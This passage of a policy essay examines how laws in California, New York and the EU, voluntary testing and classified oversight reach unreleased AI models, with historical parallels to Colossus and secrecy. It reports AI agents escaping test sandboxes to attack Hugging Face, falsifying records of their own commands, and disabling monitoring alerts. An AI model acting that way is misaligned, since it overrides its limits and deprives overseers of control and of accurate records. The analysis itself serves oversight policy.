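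A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys the model by making it available to a third party, so a model kept in-house needs no such report. But a large developer must publish and follow a general framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight.

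For an unreleased model, the most important duty is a confidential report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. A company that has made no assessment seems to have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly deals with this by holding each company to a framework, but lets the company write that framework itself.

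The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban applies only to statements, so it doesn't create a general duty to speak, but it should cover half-truths. If a company sent California a summary of its in-house risks that left out its most dangerous model, it would have trouble arguing that the summary was not misleading.

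Few people would read that summary, because the Office of Emergency Services must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know and the public can't obtain it under the state's records law. The California Legislature allowed the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that permits this does not mention the summaries of internal use. A few emergency officials could therefore know about a dangerous in-house model while the legislators who passed the law did not.

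Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is roughly the cost of renting two eight-chip B300 servers for a year at late-November prices.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that legislators also changed the test for which developers count as large from computing power to revenue.

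New York gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the Act. This power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could make New York's requirements more detailed without waiting for new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards.

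Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical words. New York will therefore get reports faster, but only about the same narrow set of events.

### What counts as an incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

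In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and California's SB 53 apparently did not require the company to tell the state. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the state said the attack fell below the threshold for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

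That reading seems too broad. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met that part of the definition, though in July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigation published in August found that some agents had falsified records of their own commands, which strengthens the case for deception. The last part of the definition is still the hardest to satisfy, because an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far from a catastrophe.

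Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. It must include the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would rather have companies report unexpected events that reveal a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if no one is hurt. They argue that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone, so requiring proof of deception before a report makes little sense.

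An OpenAI spokesperson said the company told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ calculations, or of learning that it will. The site of 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about three days. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission told providers to estimate the total number of calculations before a large training run begins, so its AI Office could learn of a model months before anyone can use it.

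The AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to both the running model and its source code. A provider that gives misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to the same limits as for other breaches. No American state has comparable powers under its frontier AI law.

Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, also from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. They also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike in California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a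 cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

The law is unsettled on how much of this applies to a model that a company never sells. The Act's duties apply to models "placed on the market", and it exempts research and development before that point. A recital, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, also exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

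A company that used an in-house model only to prove theorems would probably be exempt. If the model wrote most of the code for the company's public chatbot, or produced the answers used to train that chatbot, the AI Office could argue that the model was essential to a product. The company could reply that programmers' tools have never counted as part of the software a firm sells.

The AI Office has a second argument, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as a single model. An unreleased model made by further training a public one could therefore already fall under the Act, though a model trained from scratch would not. No court has ruled on either argument.

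### Federal law and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general federal statute requiring companies to report on unreleased models. The federal government had spent much of the previous year trying to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force.

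Congress considered going further. A bipartisan House bill published on 4 June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

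SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and pre-emption could help or hurt overseers. Regular federal audits would reveal far more about an unreleased model than a company's quarterly summary does. But if a federal law cancelled the state duties before those audits began, companies would have to report to almost nobody in the meantime.

### Voluntary testing

Official testing institutes can examine a model directly, but only if the developer agrees. The two most important are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. AISI has tested several companies' models before release under similar arrangements.

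These agreements can give an overseer a closer look at an unreleased model than any of the state laws can, because the testers run the model themselves. But the testing is tied to a planned release, so testers may never see a model meant only for internal use. A company can also decline to offer a model, restrict how testers use it, or give them only a few days. Neither institute has inspectors with a legal right to enter a company and ask what else it has trained.

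### A hypothetical in-house model

Suppose a large Californian company finishes training a model in the first week of January 2027. The model is far stronger than anything the company sells. The company has no plans to release it, but its engineers start using it for research the next day. Nobody is hurt, and the company obeys every law and honours its agreements.

| Overseer | What it learns, and when | What it can check for itself |
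|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any risk assessment, probably by the end of March | Almost nothing |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same, if the Act follows SB 53 here | Depends on rules not yet tested |
| European AI Office | Notice before or soon after training starts, if the Act covers the model. Otherwise nothing | Documents, and the model itself |
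| AISI and CAISI | Whatever the company offers, at any time or never | The model itself, on agreed terms |
| The public | Perhaps a general line in the company's framework | Nothing |

California is the overseer most likely to hear of the model, but about twelve weeks is a long wait when rivals may be only a few months behind. The summary would describe catastrophic risks and might include little about the model's other capabilities. Officials would have no copy of the model to test and no list of the company's training runs to check the summary against.

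AISI and CAISI, by contrast, have staff who could test whether the summary was right, but they have no right to access the model and may not know that California has received anything. SB 53 doesn't clearly allow the state to tell them.

The company in this example is honest. If it left the model out of its summary, the omission would probably be illegal, but California would learn of it only through an employee, a leak or an accident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence while giving government the power to verify it. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The report also argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

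California has begun to set up part of that system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a registry of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from audits needed to comply with state law. Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company had left a model out of its summary, but only if the rules gave the auditor access to more than the models the company chose to show.

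### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big test in court came from California, though mostly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued the company on 16 November. The reported claims rest on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on SB 53's penalties.

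Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents to the public.

That does not yet prove that OpenAI concealed anything from an overseer. It had no clear duty to publish most of the incidents, and it did give investigators the higher number, though it is unclear whether it volunteered the figure or gave it in response to the subpoena. But an investigator with legal powers obtained a count that readers could not have worked out from the company's reports, which is a good argument for having such powers before an accident as well as after.

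OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also listed what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pusateri has a point about incentives. KQED reported that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Other companies may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. If only companies that disclose incidents attract lawsuits, the rest have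 a reason to stay silent. Mandatory reports would reduce the advantage of silence, because every company would have to file them.

The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. Those remedies would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

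SB 53 has led to at least one public accusation. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law with its latest releases by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice that the assessments were missing because the models were public, but outsiders could not do this for a model they didn't know existed.

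### Safeguards on internal use

Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run them with fewer safeguards than customers get, especially when testing dangerous abilities. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. On this view, laws that apply only once a model is released apply too late.

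Existing safeguards are not always reliable. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds.

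Even an honest company's quarterly summary depends on what its own monitoring has caught. If AI agents can switch that monitoring off, the company may report in good faith that nothing happened. METR has argued for reports at regular intervals instead of a rush of tests before each release. Regular reports would at least give a company more time to notice that its records were incomplete.

### When the state has the model

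Colossus belonged to a government, and most of the laws above do not cover government secrets. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. If someone later uses such a system for another purpose, such as ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion leaves national security to the member states, some of which have much stronger intelligence oversight than others.

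California's law has two similar gaps. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company that trained a model for an intelligence agency under a secret contract might therefore not have to report on the model to California.

A 2009 executive order sets the main American rules on classification. Officials may classify information as Top Secret if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The order applies to information the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own model doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. A model the government commissioned could be classified from the start.

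American officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Most classified records lose that status automatically after 25 years, while Britain took 30 years to acknowledge Colossus. But an agency can exempt records whose release would harm American codebreaking, and this would cover a modern Colossus.

American law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including classified ones. The House and Senate armed services committees and defence appropriations subcommittees oversee military programmes. For the most restricted of these, known as waived special access programmes, the Pentagon may tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each of those four panels. A military AI project in that category could be lawful and fully reported even if only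 eight of the 535 members of Congress knew about it.

Inspectors general also work inside the defence department and the intelligence agencies and have broad access to records. The head of the department or agency can stop one of their investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified. An agency that followed these rules could hide a powerful model from the public for decades without hiding it from its official overseers.

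Britain now has oversight bodies that did not exist in the Colossus years. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can request information from GCHQ and the other agencies, though ministers can refuse on security grounds. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with inspectors and a panel of technical advisers, checks how the agencies use interception and related powers, and can require access to their equipment. An inspector would probably learn of a machine that processed intercepted messages, but the commissioner's job is to decide whether surveillance is lawful, so an AI model that did no surveillance could fall outside it.

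### Whether classified oversight is enough

One argument for relying on these oversight bodies is that the committees approve the secret budgets that would have to fund a frontier training run. Cleared staff can also legally take concerns to those committees or to an inspector general without going to the press. And because the overseers can keep legitimate secrets, an agency has less excuse for refusing to answer their questions.

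The Senate intelligence committee's inquiry into the CIA's interrogation programme shows that an oversight body can investigate thoroughly. The CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005. After the press reported this in 2007, the committee examined the surviving records, and its staff eventually went through more than six million pages. The committee got most of what it needed despite the missing tapes. Its staff completed the report in 2012, but the public saw none of it until the committee published a summary in 2014, more than five years after the inquiry began in 2009.

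An inquiry that long would be nearly useless for a model whose lead lasts months. The records were mostly cables and memos, which any careful lawyer can read. A committee assessing a secret model's capabilities would also need skilled testers. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since rebuilt some technical expertise. But members briefed on the most restricted programmes often can't bring their own experts to the briefings.

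Parts of the executive branch have the expertise. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. A committee could learn much more from these tests than from a briefing. But if the model belonged to the National Security Agency, the committee would be relying on the agency to test its own system. Cleared staff from CAISI or the Energy Department could provide a better check by repeating the tests, but only if the agency had told the committee that the model existed.

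## Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

Some people will have reasons not to answer even an overseer with security clearance and a right to ask questions. Most of those reasons come down to three claims: that opponents will adapt to whatever they learn, that some knowledge is dangerous in itself, and that announcing a lead speeds up a race. Developers also have a commercial reason, that rivals will copy them.

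### Opponents adapt

A target who learns that someone is reading a cipher can change it. In 1942 the Germans made two changes that set Bletchley Park back, even though they didn't know the British were reading their messages. Early that year the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines, which made finding the settings about fifty times as much work, according to Haigh and Priestley. Until November, Tunny operators sent unencrypted indicators of the wheel settings at the start of each message, so once the codebreakers had worked out a month's wheel patterns, they could read messages within a few hours of intercepting them. The Germans then dropped the indicators, and Bletchley Park turned to machines.

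This reason weakens once the opponent stops using the system, but officials in 1945 also wanted to keep their methods for use against future enemies.

With AI, the case for secrecy depends heavily on who would adapt to a disclosure. A developer that publishes exactly how it detects misuse will help some people avoid detection. But if a model finds flaws in widely used software, the developer may want to tell the software's owners so that they can fix them and protect their users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose. An intelligence agency that hoped to exploit the same flaws would want to keep them secret, as the codebreakers did.

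### Dangerous knowledge

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The clearest cases involve detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, but a general idea can be hazardous too. Someone with the right training who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a successful test shows everyone that the effort is worth making. Even discussing public facts can help an attacker by pointing out the most harmful ones.

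A company that announces a dangerous ability in its model tells readers that such a model is possible, and perhaps that they should try to build one, but it does not give them the data or show them how.

However, Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he warns that clumsy suppression can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a secrecy system get much of their status from access to its secrets, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought openness in peacetime would produce better results, even in military strength.

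OpenAI used the dangerous-knowledge argument in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI had told the public that the model existed, roughly what it could do, and why it was withholding the full version.

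### Announcing a lead

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and Bostrom describes the American Moon programme as a direct response to the embarrassment. A company that announces a big advance in AI might provoke its rivals in the same way.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, says the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. So it kept the model unreleased for most of a year, partly because it was worried about a race to build more capable AI.

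Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked professional forecasters how the launch might accelerate AI development. According to the safety document OpenAI published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly would both reduce the acceleration. OpenAI added that quiet publicity has limited value when anyone can try a model's new abilities. Its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". That wording makes it hard to tell how much of the secrecy was for safety and how much was to protect sales.

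Secrecy can also start a race, because people who can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom calls the fear reasonable given what they knew, but it turned out to be unfounded. If they had known how little progress Germany had made, some might have stayed at their universities.

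Bostrom separately argues that a country far ahead of its enemies may do better to slow down. Suppose weapons come in generations, and nobody can keep more than about one generation secret. If the leader builds the next generation early, its enemies will soon copy that too, so its lead won't stay larger for long and both sides will have more destructive weapons sooner. If this applies to AI, a developer worried about a race should consider how fast it builds models as well as how much it publicizes them.

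### Why an overseer is different

All these arguments support keeping information from the public, rivals or enemies, but none is by itself a reason to keep it from a cleared overseer. An inspector who learns that a model can help design a virus is not going to make the virus, and a confidential report to a regulator should not provoke a rival that never sees it. The overseer also rarely needs the most sensitive details, such as the model's weights.

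The usual reply is that every extra reader could leak the secret. Pozen cites an American commission on secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which warned that the likelihood of leaks grows in proportion to the size of the secrecy system.

How much inspectors add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. The November 2026 reporting on unreleased models suggests a rate of about 2,400 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 employees has about a 30 per cent chance of lasting six months. Adding twenty inspectors who leak at the same rate would lower the chance to 29 per cent. If only 50 employees know, the same twenty inspectors would lower it from 94 to 92 per cent. Neither change seems large enough to justify shutting the inspectors out.

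The calculation leaves out spies, who might be especially interested in an office that holds several companies' secrets. That risk is a good reason to limit how many inspectors see the details and to protect their records well.

An overseer might prevent some leaks. Pozen suggests that people who object to a very closely held secret may have nobody to complain to except the press. He gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme under President George W. Bush. If worried staff could go to the overseer instead, the 1,000 employees would need to leak only 2 per cent less often to offset the risk from the twenty inspectors, while the 50 employees would need to leak 40 per cent less often. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger argument against inspectors when a project is very small.

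### Defending a secret in public

Someone still has to decide which secrets are worth keeping. Pozen imagines officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who discover a new virus and say nothing for fear of causing a panic. They know more than anyone about the virus, but they have no special expertise in weighing a panic against people's interest in seeing the evidence and taking their own precautions. An AI developer that hides a dangerous ability is in a similar position, and also has money at stake.

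The philosopher Sissela Bok and the political scientist Dennis Thompson looked for a way to allow secrets in a democracy without leaving every decision to the people who keep them. Bok's 1982 book *Secrets* gives no single rule for judging them, as Kirkus Reviews pointed out at the time, but she is more suspicious of secrecy in public life than in private. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) argued that a government may keep a particular fact secret but should publicly defend its decision to keep facts of that kind secret.

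*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that the right to information and the government's right to withhold it come from the same source, because legislators who decide which documents citizens may see also decide which ones officials may keep back. The article cites, for example, a 2013 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgrade organisation that wanted information from Serbia's intelligence agency. The agency had refused to release it despite an order from the country's information commissioner. The agency could have legitimate secrets, but it could not ignore the commissioner's decision about which ones were legitimate.

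The idea is much older than Bok and Thompson. In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains a difficulty with this test. The result depends on how broadly one states the principle. For example, the police can't announce a Tuesday raid on a criminal gang, because the gang would leave on Monday. But they can easily defend the general rule that police may keep raid dates secret.

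British officials could have defended a rule that the government may protect the codebreaking methods behind Ultra. They would have had more trouble defending a rule that it may commission long official histories that leave out the codebreaking and let readers think nothing is missing. Announcing that second rule would have defeated its purpose, because readers would have started looking for the gaps.

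This doesn't settle whether the policy was wrong, because announcing the date of a police raid would defeat its purpose too. The encyclopedia endorses the philosopher David Luban's suggestion that it matters why publicity would defeat a plan. If the reason is that people would object or resist on morally good grounds, that counts against the plan, but a gang that flees a raid has no such grounds.

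Luban's version applies fairly clearly to AI. A developer could publicly defend a rule of describing dangerous abilities to regulators but not to everyone else. It could not announce a rule of hiding its most dangerous models from regulators, because they would immediately demand to see them. They would have good reason to do so, which strongly suggests that the rule is wrong.

Thompson accepted that some policies fail if the government admits, even in general terms, that they exist. An overseer with security clearance is most useful in those cases, because officials can justify the secret to them without publishing it. Deeks, a legal scholar who studies how governments give reasons in secret, finds that American officials already explain classified decisions to several audiences, including foreign allies and future administrations. A committee that controls the budget can do more about a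 bad decision than an ally who complains.

### What secrecy cost the people and the history

Tommy Flowers received an MBE, a fairly junior honour, in June 1943, before he built Colossus. After the war the government gave him £1,000, much of which he shared with his staff. His family knew only that he had done something secret and important. According to an often repeated but poorly documented story, he later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank refused because it didn't believe such a machine could work, and he wasn't allowed to say that ten of them already had.

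Colossus also caused resentment at Dollis Hill. The work took over so much space that other research groups lost staff and laboratories, and because it was secret, nobody could tell them why. In a 1977 article for the Post Office engineers' journal, Allen Coombs hoped that the leaders of those groups might feel better now that they knew the reason.

The British effort was conspicuously missing from histories of codebreaking. David Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a huge history of the subject, in 1967. Brian Randell, writing in Times Higher Education, recalls a *Washington Post* review that said the British effort would outshine every story in Kahn's book and blamed British law for its absence. When people later wrote about Colossus, many assumed that it had attacked Enigma. Paul Gannon, whose book Randell was reviewing, claims that British intelligence wanted the two confused.

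Secrecy helped cause a mistake in Randell's own account. He wrote that American codebreakers had no electronic machine from the period as large or complex as Colossus, a reasonable conclusion from what he could find. Haigh and Priestley say that records declassified later prove him wrong. The US Army built a machine called Superscritcher with more than 3,500 valves, compared with about 2,400 in a late Colossus, though it came too late to be of any use. Britain's disclosure corrected only part of the record because the American government had kept its own secrets.

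Because the papers were closed, historians also had to rely on thirty-year-old memories. Flowers remembered that, after the first Colossus succeeded, Bletchley Park didn't ask for more and "we never heard from them". Yet on 7 February 1944, two days after that machine completed its first job, Max Newman wrote that Flowers was promising a second, much faster one.

Flowers was working on an official programme when he built the first Colossus, though he may well have paid for some things himself. Haigh and Priestley found that in February 1943 Churchill's chief military adviser sent the Post Office's engineer-in-chief a note authorising "every facility" for the work on codebreaking machines. They therefore also reject the more familiar story that Flowers built the machine with his own money while Bletchley Park's managers ignored him. A historian with access to the files could have checked that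 story with Flowers in 1950, when he was 44.

### The ENIAC patent case

Colossus also played no part in the most expensive dispute over who invented the computer. In May 1967 the electronics company Honeywell sued Sperry Rand, whose subsidiary held the ENIAC patent, and the subsidiary sued Honeywell for infringement the same day. Honeywell said the patent was broad enough to dominate the whole data-processing industry.

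Judge Earl Larson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled the patent invalid on 19 October 1973, in *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* (1973). One ground was that ENIAC had been in public use for more than a year before its designers applied for the patent. They had shown it to the press in February 1946 but did not apply until June 1947. Scientific American's *Who Built the First Computer* (2009) quotes Larson's further finding that they had "derived that subject matter from one Dr. John Vincent Atanasoff", a physicist in Iowa. Atanasoff had built a small electronic calculator before the United States entered the war.

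Randell had published the name Colossus the year before, but the British government did not confirm the machine's existence until two years after the ruling.

Colossus would probably not have changed the verdict. Under the rules Larson applied, public use counted against a patent only if it happened in the United States, and a printed description counted only if people in the field could obtain it. A secret machine in Buckinghamshire met neither condition. A few top-secret reports to Washington probably would not have counted as publication either.

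The historical record suffered because many people took Larson's ruling as an official answer to who invented the electronic computer, which it was never meant to give. Larson had to decide between the parties in front of him, and neither had any reason to call a witness from Dollis Hill.

### Did secrecy hold back British computing?

Copeland thinks the world lost a great deal through the secrecy and dismantling of Colossus. He suggests that the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier if eight of the machines had been in public hands from mid-1945. This is hard to believe, because both depended on cheap transistors and integrated circuits, and a few more valve machines in 1945 would not obviously have produced those any sooner.

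Randell thought Colossus influenced later computing mainly through the people who knew about it. Newman set up the computing laboratory at Manchester and took Jack Good with him. Alan Turing, who knew about Colossus, went to the National Physical Laboratory to design a computer. Coombs and his colleague Bill Chandler later built a computer at Dollis Hill. None of them could tell a sceptical committee about Colossus, but they all knew that thousands of valves could work together reliably, which many engineers still doubted.

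The opposing view is that Colossus had little influence on how later computers worked. Two former radar engineers, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, built the first Manchester computer around a memory that stored information on a cathode-ray tube. A 1945 American report by the mathematician John von Neumann had spread the idea of keeping the program in memory. Newman had wanted the old Colossi mainly for parts.

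These views are compatible, since people can bring confidence from one project to another without bringing the design. Britain also had the first working stored-program computer by June 1948, so any delay to its leading projects cannot have been very long. The loss is harder to judge for engineers outside that small circle, who had to discover for themselves what Flowers already knew. Secrecy caused that loss rather than dismantling, because Flowers could still have lectured on what he knew if every Colossus had been destroyed.

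### What outsiders lose when a model is secret

Outside researchers find many of the ways AI systems fail, but they can't test a model they don't know exists, and what they learn from a public model may not apply to a stronger one. When Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022, its own staff could study the model's safety, but a university group with a better test had no reason to offer it. Pozen similarly argues that when government officials hide what they are doing from the public, they don't find out what the public could have told them.

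This loss can be large even if the developer is honest and careful. Its researchers share an employer and often the same assumptions, and they may have spent months on the model they are judging. A security-cleared testing institute would help, but it has far fewer people than the universities and companies that study public models.

Lawmakers have a related problem, because they tend to write rules for the models they can see. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament voted to add some in June 2023, about seven months after the launch of ChatGPT. That timing suggests that legislators respond strongly to systems that they and their voters have tried. Secrecy does not explain the gap in the first proposal, since OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to customers since 2020.

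If the best public model can't do something dangerous, a legislator may reasonably put off a rule about it for a year. A developer with a stronger private model may know that AI can already do it. The developer could still oppose the rule as premature, and the legislator couldn't tell whether it was sincere. Legislators can partly protect themselves by basing rules on the amount of computing used in training, which doesn't require them to know what the latest model can do. They still have to choose the threshold, the reporting deadlines and the size of the fines, and they will choose badly if they think the most capable models are a year further off than they are.
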